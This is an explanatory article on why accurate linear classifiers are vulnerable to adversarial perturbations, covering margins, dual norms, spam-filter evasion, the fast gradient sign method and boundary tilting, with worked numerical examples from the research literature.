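# Linear classifiers and adversarial examples: why tasks that are easy to learn can be hard to learn robustly

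## What are linear classifiers and adversarial examples, and what does it mean to learn robustly?

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds up the results, and checks which side of a threshold the sum falls on. Linear classifiers are among the oldest tools in machine learning and remain common because they take little computation to train and work well on problems with thousands of coordinates, such as sorting email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the textbook example, someone adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda. A person still sees a panda, but the classifier labels it as a different animal. Adversarial examples became famous through deep neural networks, but linear classifiers have them too, and for linear classifiers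 one can work out by hand how large the alteration has to be.

A linear classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and has a list of d weights, w, and a bias, b. It computes a score, w·x + b, where w·x is the dot product w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, and its answer is the sign of that score, sign(w·x + b). The points with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. A spam filter might have one coordinate per word in the dictionary, equal to 1 if the word appears in the message and 0 if not, with positive weights on words typical of spam and negative weights on words typical of ordinary mail. Lowd and Meek (2005) point out in *Adversarial Learning* that several methods with other names produce linear classifiers, including the naive Bayes models behind many spam filters. Naive Bayes adds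 up, word by word, the logarithm of how much more likely the evidence is in spam than in ordinary mail, which gives a linear score.

### How a learner finds the weights

The perceptron, which dates from the 1950s, is the simplest method. It starts with all weights at zero and goes through the training examples one at a time, each with a label y of +1 or −1. It changes w only when the current rule misclassifies an example, by adding y·x to w. Logistic regression turns the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible. This is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a bad local optimum. The support vector machine (SVM) maximizes the distance between the hyperplane and the nearest training point.

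Learning a linear classifier is easy when the classes are separable, meaning that some hyperplane puts every example on its correct side. The perceptron then finds such a hyperplane after a limited number of corrections. To prove this, we can fold b into w by giving every input an extra coordinate fixed at 1. Suppose some weight vector w* of length 1 separates the examples, with every example at least γ away from its boundary, and suppose no input is longer than R. Each correction raises w·w* by at least γ. It raises the squared length of w by at most R², because corrections only happen when w·(yx) ≤ 0. So after k corrections, kγ ≤ w·w* ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)². With R = 10 and γ = 0.5, that is at most 400 corrections, regardless of how many coordinates the input has.

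If γ is tiny, this bound is poor, but linear programming can still find a separating rule in polynomial time, because each labelled example is a linear inequality in w and b. A linear rule has only d + 1 adjustable numbers, and the number of examples that is enough to guarantee an error rate below η on new data grows roughly as d/η. Separable linear tasks are therefore efficiently learnable, meaning that the number of samples and computing steps required grows only polynomially with the dimension.

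### Norms, margins and robust error

"Small alteration" needs a unit of measurement. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the coordinates. Its L2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length, and its L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, in whichever norm one has picked. (For images, a common choice lets every pixel move by 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, which is an L-infinity budget.)

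Adding δ to the input changes the score by exactly w·δ. How much damage can a budget of ε do? Under L-infinity, the attacker moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction hurts, and the score shifts by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which is ε times the L1 norm of w. Under L2, the best move is straight along w, and the score shifts by ε times the Euclidean length of w. In each case the number that multiplies ε is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*. The margin of a point is its distance to the decision boundary in the chosen norm, and it follows at once:

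margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*

For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the point x = (2, 1), the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The Euclidean length of w is 5, so the L2 margin is 5/5 = 1, and the shortest step to the boundary is (−0.6, −0.8). The L1 norm of w is 7, so the L-infinity margin is 5/7, or about 0.71, and subtracting that amount from both coordinates makes the score zero. The two margins are close in two dimensions but can be far apart in thousands. An influential 2014 account explained adversarial examples by the way many tiny coordinate changes add up.

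The formula gives the distance to the boundary, so a perturbation must be slightly larger than that to change the predicted class. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) uses an L-infinity perturbation of twice the margin, which turns a score of s into −s.

Standard error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share it gets wrong after the worst perturbation within the budget. For a linear classifier, robust error can be computed without searching for that perturbation, because a point with label y counts toward it (leaving aside exact ties) when y(w·x + b) < ε‖w‖*. If the example point has label +1, it counts toward robust error under an L-infinity budget of 0.8 but not under an L2 budget of 0.8. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore needs to specify both a norm and a budget. A task is robustly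 learnable, for a given norm and budget, when a learner can reach low robust error on it, not just low standard error.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Once the attacker has moved x to a new point x′, whether the classifier is "wrong" depends on what we compare its answer with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by the comparison used. Below, h is the classifier and c is the true labelling.

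- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's answer has flipped.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong by the true label of the new point.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer is wrong by the true label of the original point.

A perfect classifier shows how the definitions differ. Suppose the rule above, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, also gives the true labels, so that h and c agree everywhere. Subtracting 0.8 from both coordinates of (2, 1) gives (1.2, 0.2), whose score is −0.6. The prediction has changed and no longer matches the original label, so this is an adversarial example under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But the true label has changed too, so the classifier is still correct. Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples at any budget. Under the other two, it can appear far from robust because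 the attacker is allowed to change a point's true label.

The definitions can also disagree about an imperfect classifier, and in the opposite direction. Diochnos and colleagues studied conjunctions, rules that answer "yes" only if every variable on a list equals 1. A conjunction of k variables is a linear classifier that adds them up and puts the threshold at k − ½. Suppose the true rule lists 5 variables, the learned rule lists those 5 plus 35 unnecessary ones, and inputs are random strings of zeros and ones. The learned rule nearly always answers "no", and it is right about 97% of the time. To flip its answer, an attacker must switch on every listed variable that is off, which takes about 20 changes on average. To make it wrong, the attacker only has to switch on those of the 5 true variables that are off, which takes about 2.5 changes on average. The correct answer is then "yes", but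 the learned rule still answers "no". Counting the changes needed to flip the prediction would therefore make this classifier seem eight times as robust as it is. FIND-S, a classic learning algorithm, tends to produce overlong conjunctions like this one.

Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error-region definition should be the default, but it requires the true label of the perturbed point, which for a doctored photograph means asking a person. Most researchers instead assume that the classifier was right about the original and that the budget is too small to change the true class. When both assumptions hold, the three definitions coincide. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reason that the definitions nearly coincide for accurate classifiers and small perturbations. Petersen and Zech include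 the assumptions in their definition, so x′ counts as an adversarial example only if x and x′ share a true class and the classifier is right about x and wrong about x′. Robust error as defined above follows the corrupted-instance convention, so if the budget is large enough to change the true class, even a classifier that always gives the true label has nonzero robust error. Attacks that leave the true class score exactly unchanged avoid this problem.

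### From spam filters to deep networks

The early attacks on linear classifiers came from work on spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tested a naive Bayes filter on a collection with 481 spam messages. At its most aggressive setting, the filter missed 94 of them. When a simulated spammer who knew the filter's weights added up to 20 words to each message, choosing those that counted most strongly toward "legitimate", the filter missed all 481. A spammer limited to swapping words for synonyms got 408 through. Dalvi and colleagues then rebuilt the filter to anticipate the added words, which reduced the misses to 93, but this required knowing the spammer's options and costs in advance.

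Real spammers don't know the weights. Lowd and Meek therefore gave their attacker nothing but one spam message, one legitimate message and the ability to send test mail and see what the filter blocked. For classifiers with continuous inputs they proved that a polynomial number of such queries recovers the weights to any desired accuracy. The cheapest attack then puts the whole change into the single coordinate with the most weight per unit of cost. (This is the dual norm again. If the attacker pays for the sum of all changes, which is the L1 norm, the dual norm of w is its largest single weight.)

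They also ran the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of word changes needed to get a spam message through ranged from 10 to 34, depending on the filter and on the words the attacker could use. These medians make the attack look slightly more effective than it was, because they exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first useful word (16% for one filter and 28% for the other). The worst successful run took 761 changes.

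As late as 2013, many researchers hoped that classifiers with curved boundaries would resist attacks better than linear ones. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013, gave them reason to doubt it. Its method changes a malicious sample in small steps that lower the classifier's score, while keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. For a linear classifier, the direction of these steps is always directly opposite w. For a neural network, or an SVM with a curved boundary, the direction changes from point to point but can still be computed with calculus. A new difficulty is that the steps can end in a region with no data, where the score means very little, so Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the sample toward known legitimate ones. They also considered an attacker who cannot see the target, and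 who trains a substitute on similar data and attacks that instead. They found that systems for detecting malware in PDF files were easy to evade.

Around the same time, at the end of 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks for object recognition change their answers when an image changes by an amount nobody can see. That result made the subject famous, and much of the later literature treats it as the beginning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object that the field is a decade older. Biggio has a stake in this as first author of the other 2013 paper, but the spam work supports the claim. Szegedy's result was new because the change was invisible. The altered photograph looks like the original, whereas a reader can see twenty stray words in a spam message.

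### Accuracy and margin

An example adapted from Petersen and Zech shows how a classifier can make no mistakes and still be fragile. Every input lies on the horizontal axis, at (t, 0) with t uniform between −1 and 1, and the true class is the sign of the first coordinate. A linear classifier with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0.01, 0.99) both have zero standard error, because their scores on (t, 0), which are t and 0.01t, always have the right sign. If an adversary can move each input by an L2 distance of up to 0.02, the first classifier's robust error is 2%, all of it from points within 0.02 of the true boundary. The second classifier's robust error is 100%. Even at (1, 0), which is a full unit from the true boundary, its margin is only about 0.01, so moving the point down by slightly more than that changes the predicted class.

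The two classifiers would have the same error on any test set drawn from this distribution, because standard error depends only on the sign of the score at points in the data. The margin depends on the size of the score relative to the weights, including weights on directions in which the data hardly varies.

A perceptron started at zero would not pick the second classifier, because it never puts weight on a coordinate that is always zero, and an SVM would choose the first. But real inputs have thousands of coordinates that are only faintly informative or are just noise, and a learner will put some weight on many of them. Accuracy on ordinary data gives little indication of the margin either way, so the puzzle is why learners that reach high accuracy so easily end up with margins far smaller than the distance to any real change of class.

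## How can a tiny perturbation flip an accurate linear classifier?

A linear score is a sum with one term for each coordinate. An attacker who changes every coordinate slightly can make all the changes push the sum in the same direction. Random noise of the same size pushes some terms up and others down, so most of it cancels. With thousands of coordinates, the attacker can move the score much more than the noise does.

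### The worst perturbation for a given budget

The rule that a budget of ε shifts the score by at most ε times the dual norm of the weights comes from Hölder's inequality. Write ‖δ‖_p for the p-norm, (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), which is the Euclidean length when p = 2 and approaches the largest single change as p grows. If 1/p + 1/q = 1, then

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p

To prove the inequality, we first rescale w and δ so that both norms equal 1. Any two non-negative numbers a and b satisfy ab ≤ a^q/q + b^p/p. Applying this to each product |wᵢ||δᵢ| and adding the results gives a total of at most 1/q + 1/p = 1, and undoing the rescaling gives the inequality. For L-infinity, q = 1 and the bound is the familiar ε times the L1 norm of w.

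The attacker can always reach this limit. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, write out the perturbation that lowers the score the most:

δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ) · |wᵢ|^(q/p) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1)

Substituting this into w·δ gives exactly −ε‖w‖_q, because 1 + q/p = q. For L-infinity, the formula reduces to −ε·sign(w), which uses only the signs of the weights.

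A linear classifier with more than two classes has one weight vector per class and picks the class with the highest score. To change the prediction from class r to class s, the attacker has to close the gap between their scores, so the same formula applies with w_r − w_s in place of w.

The number of coordinates matters more when the weights are spread evenly. Suppose w has Euclidean length 1 and 10,000 coordinates. If all the weight is on one coordinate, the L1 norm is 1 and the other 9,999 coordinates are useless to the attacker. If all the weights are equal in size, the L1 norm is √10,000 = 100. Petersen and Zech point out that weights pointing in a random direction behave like the second case, because their L1 norm exceeds any fixed number with a probability that approaches 1 as the dimension grows. With 10,000 coordinates, the L1 norm is typically about 80.

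### An example with 10,000 coordinates

In the two-class Gaussian model, the classes are Gaussian clouds whose means are opposite vectors. Suppose the data has 10,000 coordinates and two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each coordinate equals 0.03y plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any single coordinate then matches the class only 51.2% of the time.

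The ideal rule averages all the coordinates and takes the sign. The average has mean 0.03y. Its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, because independent noise partly cancels. The rule therefore makes a mistake only when the average lands more than three standard deviations on the wrong side of its mean, so it is right 99.87% of the time. With 100 coordinates it would be right only 62% of the time.

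A learner who doesn't know the means can estimate them by averaging y·x over labelled samples and use the result as w. With 10,000 samples, each weight is 0.03 plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.01. For an input of class +1, the mean score is close to 10,000 × 0.03² = 9. The squared length of w is about 10, of which 9 comes from the true means and 1 (10,000 × 0.01²) from the estimation errors. The score's standard deviation equals the length of w, which is about 3.16. The mean score is therefore 9/3.16 = 2.85 standard deviations from zero, and the learned rule is right 99.78% of the time. The task is easy by ordinary standards, since the learner needs only one pass through the data and no optimization.

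Now an attacker subtracts a small amount from every coordinate of a class +1 input, or adds it if the class is −1. The average moves by that amount, and its spread stays the same. The table shows how this affects the ideal rule for inputs of class +1.

| Change to each coordinate | Mean of the average | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.01 | 99.87% |
| +0.06 or −0.06 at random | 0.03 | 0.01002 | 99.86% |
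| −0.03 | 0 | 0.01 | 50% |
| −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13% |

The learned rule does no better. The L1 norm of its weights is about 300, so changing each coordinate by 0.06 shifts the mean score by 18, from +9 to −9, and accuracy falls to 0.22%. Yet 0.06 is about a seventeenth of the ordinary variation in a single coordinate, and the whole perturbation has an L2 length of 6, compared with about 100 for a typical input.

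Subtracting 0.06 from every coordinate of a class +1 input gives a point with exactly the distribution of class −1, so no classifier could resist that attack. In this respect the example is harsher than the doctored photograph of a panda, which still shows a panda after the faint noise is added.

### Random noise against worst-case noise

In the second row of the table, a coin flip decides the direction of each coordinate's change. The average of 10,000 such changes has a standard deviation of 0.06/100 = 0.0006. Added to natural variation of 0.01, this causes only two or three extra mistakes per 100,000 inputs. Even with random changes of ±3, which are fifty times larger and three times the natural noise, the ideal rule is right 83% of the time.

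In any linear classifier, only the component of a perturbation along the weight vector w changes the score; the rest runs parallel to the boundary. For a random perturbation of L2 length η in d dimensions, that component has a typical size of η/√d, because the squared components add up to η² and a random direction favors none of them. A worst-case perturbation lies entirely along w, so random noise has to be longer by a factor of order √d to change the score as much.

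Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved a precise version of this for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They defined adversarial robustness as the average L2 length of the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction. They defined robustness to random noise as the greatest length at which noise flips the prediction with probability at most t, averaged over inputs. When t is below 1/12, robustness to random noise is at least √d/√(2 ln(2/t)) times adversarial robustness and at most √d/√(1 − 12t) times adversarial robustness.

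These limits are fairly wide, but in high dimensions the ratio can be estimated more precisely. The component of random noise along w is then nearly Gaussian, and a Gaussian variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. So with t = 1% the ratio should be about √d/2.33. Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear SVM to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, using images of 784 pixels scaled to length 1. Flipping the prediction took an average perturbation of 0.08, compared with 0.97 for random noise. The ratio is 12, which matches √784/2.33. For photographs of airplanes and automobiles, with 3,072 coordinates, the figures were 0.04 and 0.94, a ratio of about 24, which also matches the formula.

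### The distance between the class means

Fawzi and colleagues also proved a limit on how far an accurate linear classifier's boundary can be from the data, regardless of how the classifier was trained. The √d factor doesn't determine this distance, because it only compares two kinds of noise.

The argument is short. Suppose the two classes are equally common, b = 0, and the classifier makes no mistakes. The L2 distance from an input to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖. Since every answer is right, |w·x| equals y(w·x). Averaging over both classes turns this into w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/(2‖w‖), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. The dot product of a vector with a direction of length 1 is never more than the vector's own length, so

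average L2 margin ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The limit is looser for a classifier that makes mistakes. If no input is longer than M and the classifier has an error rate of R, the right-hand side increases by 2MR.

In the 10,000-coordinate example, the class means are 6 apart, which gives a limit of 3, and the ideal rule's average margin is almost exactly 3. (Gaussian inputs have no maximum length, so the error term doesn't strictly apply, but the rule's rare mistakes add less than 0.001 to its average margin.)

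The class means of real images are often close together, because objects appear in many positions, sizes and colors, and averaging over them removes most of what makes a class recognizable. For the 4s and 5s, half the distance between the means was 0.14, while the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72. For the airplanes and automobiles, the two numbers were 0.06 and 0.39. A linear classifier that made no mistakes on these images would therefore have to be fragile.

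The SVMs did make mistakes, though, and the theorem's error term raises the limit considerably. On the digits, a training error of 4.8% adds about 0.1. On the photographs, a training error of 14.5% adds 0.29, which makes the limit several times the margin of 0.04 that Fawzi and colleagues measured. The limit is therefore much more informative for linear classifiers that are nearly perfect than for mediocre ones.

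They also built a task in which the fragility clearly comes from using only linear rules. Every image is a square grid of d pixels containing one full line. In class +1, the line is vertical and every pixel is brighter by a tiny amount a. In class −1, the line is horizontal and every pixel is darker by a. A linear rule can't separate the classes by the line's direction, because each pixel is on a vertical line as often as on a horizontal one. But it can add up all the pixels and detect the difference in brightness. This rule makes no mistakes, and its L2 margin is a√d on every image, the largest that any perfect linear classifier can achieve here.

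In a 2×2 image with a = 0.05, the margin is 0.1, so changing each pixel by slightly more than 0.05 flips the linear classifier's answer. A rule that multiplies pairs of pixels, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, does detect the line's direction and also makes no mistakes. Flipping its answer takes a perturbation of length 0.71, whatever the value of a.

### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

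Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier explanations tended to blame the networks' extreme nonlinearity, perhaps together with overfitting.

Their argument starts from the precision of the data. A digital photograph usually stores each pixel value in 8 bits and discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier has no good reason to react to changes that a camera would throw away. But if the average weight has size m, the perturbation ε·sign(w) shifts the score by εmd. The shift grows with the number of coordinates while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography", with the classifier picking up a faint pattern that matches its weights even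 when everything else in the image is far stronger. (The score of the unaltered input can grow with d as well, which is why other researchers dispute that dimension is the cause.)

The argument suggests a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes the loss J, which measures how badly the model fits the correct label, and computes its gradient with respect to the input. It then moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

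δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Using the sign of the loss gradient to find the worst L-infinity perturbation is exact for logistic regression but approximate for a neural network, because it treats the network as linear near the input. For logistic regression with score s = w·x + b, the loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), and its gradient with respect to x is −y·w times a positive number. The sign of the gradient is therefore −y·sign(w), which is the direction of the worst L-infinity perturbation given by Hölder's inequality.

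Goodfellow and colleagues tested this perturbation on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% with ε = 0.25. To a person, the pattern of signs looks nothing like a 3 or a 7. On all ten digits, a softmax regression, which is also linear, misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed images with an average confidence of 79.3%.

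A budget of 0.25 is about 64 times the 1/255 used in the argument about precision, so the change is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this budget on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and that people can easily read the altered digits. That seems fair, but the experiment then shows that a linear classifier fails on legible images, and is much weaker evidence that it fails on changes nobody can see.

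The choice of norm also matters. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 7. A real 3 and a real 7 can be as little as 3.96 apart in L2 norm, according to a lecture by Goodfellow that Fawzi and colleagues discuss. An attacker allowed an L2 perturbation of 7 could therefore turn one digit into the other, whereas an attacker with an L-infinity limit of 0.25 cannot turn a blank pixel into ink. Fawzi and colleagues agree that L-infinity is probably the better choice for MNIST, but not for images in general. They drew a basketball and a soccer ball so faintly that no pixel differs by more than 0.11 between the two pictures, which means an L-infinity perturbation of 0.11 can change one ball into the other.

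If a perturbation works because of its direction, it should work on many inputs and against many models. For a linear classifier, it works on many inputs because the worst perturbation is the same for every input of a class. It also works against other models when different training sets lead to similar weights. In the 10,000-coordinate example, if a second learner uses 10,000 fresh samples, about 0.3% of its weights differ in sign from the first learner's. An attack of 0.06 per coordinate, computed from the first learner's weights alone, reduces the second learner's accuracy to 0.23%, almost the same as under an attack designed for it.

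Goodfellow and colleagues looked for the same effect between a deep network and softmax regression. When both models misclassified a digit altered to fool the network, they assigned it to the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. This fits the idea that the network had learned something close to a linear rule, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain all the shared mistakes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of a network, which counts against taking the idea literally.

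A linear classifier can be trained against this attack by replacing ys with ys − ε‖w‖₁ in the training loss, because the worst perturbation has a formula. This resembles penalizing large weights, except that the penalty fades once the model classifies the training inputs with a comfortable margin. Training this way favors weights that give a high score relative to their L1 norm. It doesn't help in the 10,000-coordinate example, because the ideal rule's mean score is already 0.03 times its L1 norm, and no choice of weights can exceed that ratio. Goodfellow and colleagues are pessimistic about linear models generally, because a linear score changes at the same rate everywhere and so can't be flat around each training point and still give different answers at different points.

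### Accuracy, resistance to noise and fragility in one model

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved that these properties occur together in a single model. Each class is a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The centers are a distance c on either side of the boundary, the flat surface x₁ = 0, so the balls overlap almost completely when c is small. If inputs are uniform within each ball, the following limits hold. The numbers are for d = 10,000 and c = 0.05.

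- The classifier's error rate is at most ½(1 − c²)^(d/2), which is less than 2 in a million.
- The share of inputs that no perturbation of L2 length r can push into error is at most ½(1 − (r − c)²)^(d/2). For r = 0.1 this is also less than 2 in a million.
- A random perturbation of length r leads to a misclassification with probability at most (1 − (c/(1 + r))²)^(d/2). This is about 3 in 100,000 for r = 0.1 and 0.4% for r = 0.5.
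- If a perturbation pushes one input more than g past the boundary, it also flips another input of the same class with probability at least (1 − (1 − g²/4)^(d/2))². For g = 0.1 this is more than 99.999%.

The attack is also easy to find, because the gradient of the loss points straight at the boundary. The inputs need not be uniformly distributed. If their density is at most A times the uniform density, each of the small terms above grows by a factor of at most A. Sutton and colleagues prove more general versions for boundaries that curve gently.

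The reason is the same as in the Gaussian example. In a high-dimensional ball of radius 1, a single coordinate of a random point is almost always tiny, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 when d = 10,000. Nearly every input is therefore about 0.05 from the boundary. This distance is five standard deviations, which is enough for excellent accuracy, but it is only a twentieth of the ball's radius.

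Testing with random noise can miss the problem only if the distance to the boundary does not shrink as the dimension grows. Sutton and colleagues also studied two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, on either side of the boundary. Typical inputs are then within about 1/√d of the boundary, and random noise moves them toward or away from it by a similar amount. Random noise with length equal to the radius flips about a quarter of the inputs in any high dimension, so testing would reveal the problem. With a small fixed margin between the half-balls, the same test would miss it in high dimensions. The results also depend on measuring noise by its L2 length. Noise with a fixed size per coordinate has an L2 length that grows with √d, and in this model it can cause errors at any dimension.

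To see whether trained classifiers behave this way, Sutton and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs with 3,072 coordinates. In the median case, the network classified 95.8% of test images correctly, and a gradient attack succeeded on 90% of them. They also tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. Only 2.6% of these images were ever misclassified with perturbations up to five times as long as the successful attack, but at ten times the length, 41% were.

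The first figure agrees qualitatively with the theory, but both figures are much higher than a flat boundary would allow. Sutton and colleagues proved that, in d dimensions, random noise up to k times an input's distance from a flat boundary crosses it with probability at most ½(1 − 1/k²)^(d/2). With k = 10 and d = 3,072, making 2,000 attempts per image should flip at most about 0.02% of images. Either the networks' boundaries curve toward the images, or the attack, which searched along a single gradient direction, overestimated the distance to them.

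## Is high dimension the cause, or where the boundary lies?

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) argued that a classifier is fragile when its decision boundary lies close to the data, which can happen in any dimension. In their account, the boundary gets there by tilting toward directions in which the data hardly varies. They rejected the explanation that high dimension causes fragility by letting thousands of tiny changes add up to a large change in score.

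### A tilted boundary in two dimensions

The classifier with weights (0.01, 0.99), which was accurate on inputs along the horizontal axis but had almost no margin, is an example of tilting. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for every input of class +1 and −1 for every input of class −1, and the second coordinate lies between −0.01 and 0.01 in both classes. Weights of (1, 0) put the boundary on the vertical axis, at a distance of 1 from every input. Rotating the boundary by 89 degrees gives weights of (cos 89°, sin 89°), or about (0.017, 1). An input (1, z) has a score of about 0.017 + z, which is positive for every z in the data, so the tilted classifier makes no errors either. But the boundary's average distance from the inputs has fallen from 1 to about 0.017, although the classes are still 2 apart.

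The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. Let θ be the angle between w and the line through the two class means. If the classes are equally common, and misclassified inputs count as negative distances, then

average L2 distance to the boundary = ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ cos θ

Fawzi and colleagues proved a limit for accurate linear classifiers that corresponds to θ = 0, or no tilt. With a suitable bias, a linear classifier with no tilt is the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean.

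Tilting barely reduces accuracy if the data hardly varies in the direction of the tilt. Tanay and Griffin calculated this for Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of inputs. If the class means differ only along the first direction, the average distance to the boundary falls by a factor of 6.3. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) deliberately used tilting to make models more vulnerable.

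### Repeated pixels and separate weak features

Tanay and Griffin object to the argument from dimension because the score of the unaltered input also grows with dimension. For example, the classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 gives the point (2, 1) a score of 5 and an L-infinity margin of 5/7. If we repeat each coordinate and its weight 100 times and multiply the bias by 100, changing every coordinate by ε shifts the score by 700ε instead of 7ε, but the score itself is 500, so the margin is still 5/7. The L2 margin rises from 1 to 10, but the L2 distance between any two inputs also grows tenfold, so the margin is the same relative to the data.

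They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which multiplied the number of coordinates by 51. A linear SVM had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the test images took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, and the altered digits looked much the same.

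Tanay and Griffin also built a task with 10,000-pixel images on which a linear classifier isn't fragile. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half gray to reach the SVM's boundary, and a person would also call that image halfway between the classes. They admit the task is artificial, but it shows that linearity and high dimension don't guarantee adversarial examples.

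A good reply to the pixel-repetition argument is that repeated pixels carry no new information and so can't make a classifier more accurate, whereas separate features with independent noise can. In the two-class Gaussian model with a noise level of 1, the ideal rule is 99.87% accurate when each coordinate's mean is 3/√d away from zero. That distance is 0.3 with 100 coordinates, 0.03 with 10,000 and 0.003 with a million. The rule's average L-infinity margin is also 3/√d, so at a fixed accuracy the attacker needs smaller changes as the dimension grows.

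High dimension makes high accuracy possible when every feature is weak. Tilting is not involved, because the ideal rule in this model is the nearest centroid classifier. If a classifier was already accurate without weak features, adding them doesn't reduce its margin unless the learner shifts weight onto them.

Real images fall between these cases. Neighboring pixels are nearly copies of each other, but a sharper photograph also contains new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that deep networks become easier to attack as true resolution rises.

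### Directions that the data never uses

Extra coordinates can also do harm when they carry no information. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, considered logistic regression on data that occupies only a few of the available dimensions. The data determines the weights in those few dimensions and leaves the rest essentially random. They argued that the more spare dimensions there are, the more likely the boundary is to pass close to the data.

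The size of the effect depends on the initial weights. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 or −1 according to class, and 10,000 other coordinates are always zero. The weights start at random values with a standard deviation of 0.01, and training brings the first weight to 1. The other weights never change, because each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs, which are zero in those coordinates. These 10,000 weights have an L2 norm of 1, so the boundary tilts by 45 degrees and the L2 margin falls from 1 to 0.71. Their L1 norm is about 80, which reduces the L-infinity margin from 1 to about 0.012. With 100 other coordinates instead of 10,000, the two margins would be 0.995 and 0.56.

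So dimension and tilting can work together. But starting the weights at zero avoids this problem, and weight decay shrinks any weight that the data doesn't support. Directions with a little variance are more dangerous than directions with none. Tanay and Griffin's SVMs put no weight on directions in which the digits never varied, because those directions can't help to fit the training set.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimated the effective dimension of each class in CIFAR-10, using a measure that counts the directions with substantial variance. Of the 3,072 dimensions available, the real images of a class spread over about 10, while the inputs that a standard network confidently assigned to a class spread over about 3,060.

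### How weight decay controls the tilt

L2 regularization, or weight decay, adds a penalty on the squared length of w to the training loss. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) uses the shape of the loss to explain why this penalty affects the angle of the boundary. An input's score is its distance to the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖, so the length of w determines which inputs influence training.

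In logistic regression, an input's influence on the weights is 1/(1 + e^(‖w‖t)), where t is its signed distance from the boundary, negative if the input is misclassified. If ‖w‖ = 0.1, an input correctly classified at a distance of 1 has an influence of 0.475, and one misclassified at the same distance has an influence of 0.525, so every input counts about equally. Minimizing the loss then amounts to maximizing the average signed distance, which gives a boundary parallel to that of the nearest centroid classifier. If ‖w‖ = 10, the influences are 0.00005 and 0.99995, so training turns the boundary to correct the mistakes. Heavy weight decay keeps ‖w‖ small, which keeps the tilt small.

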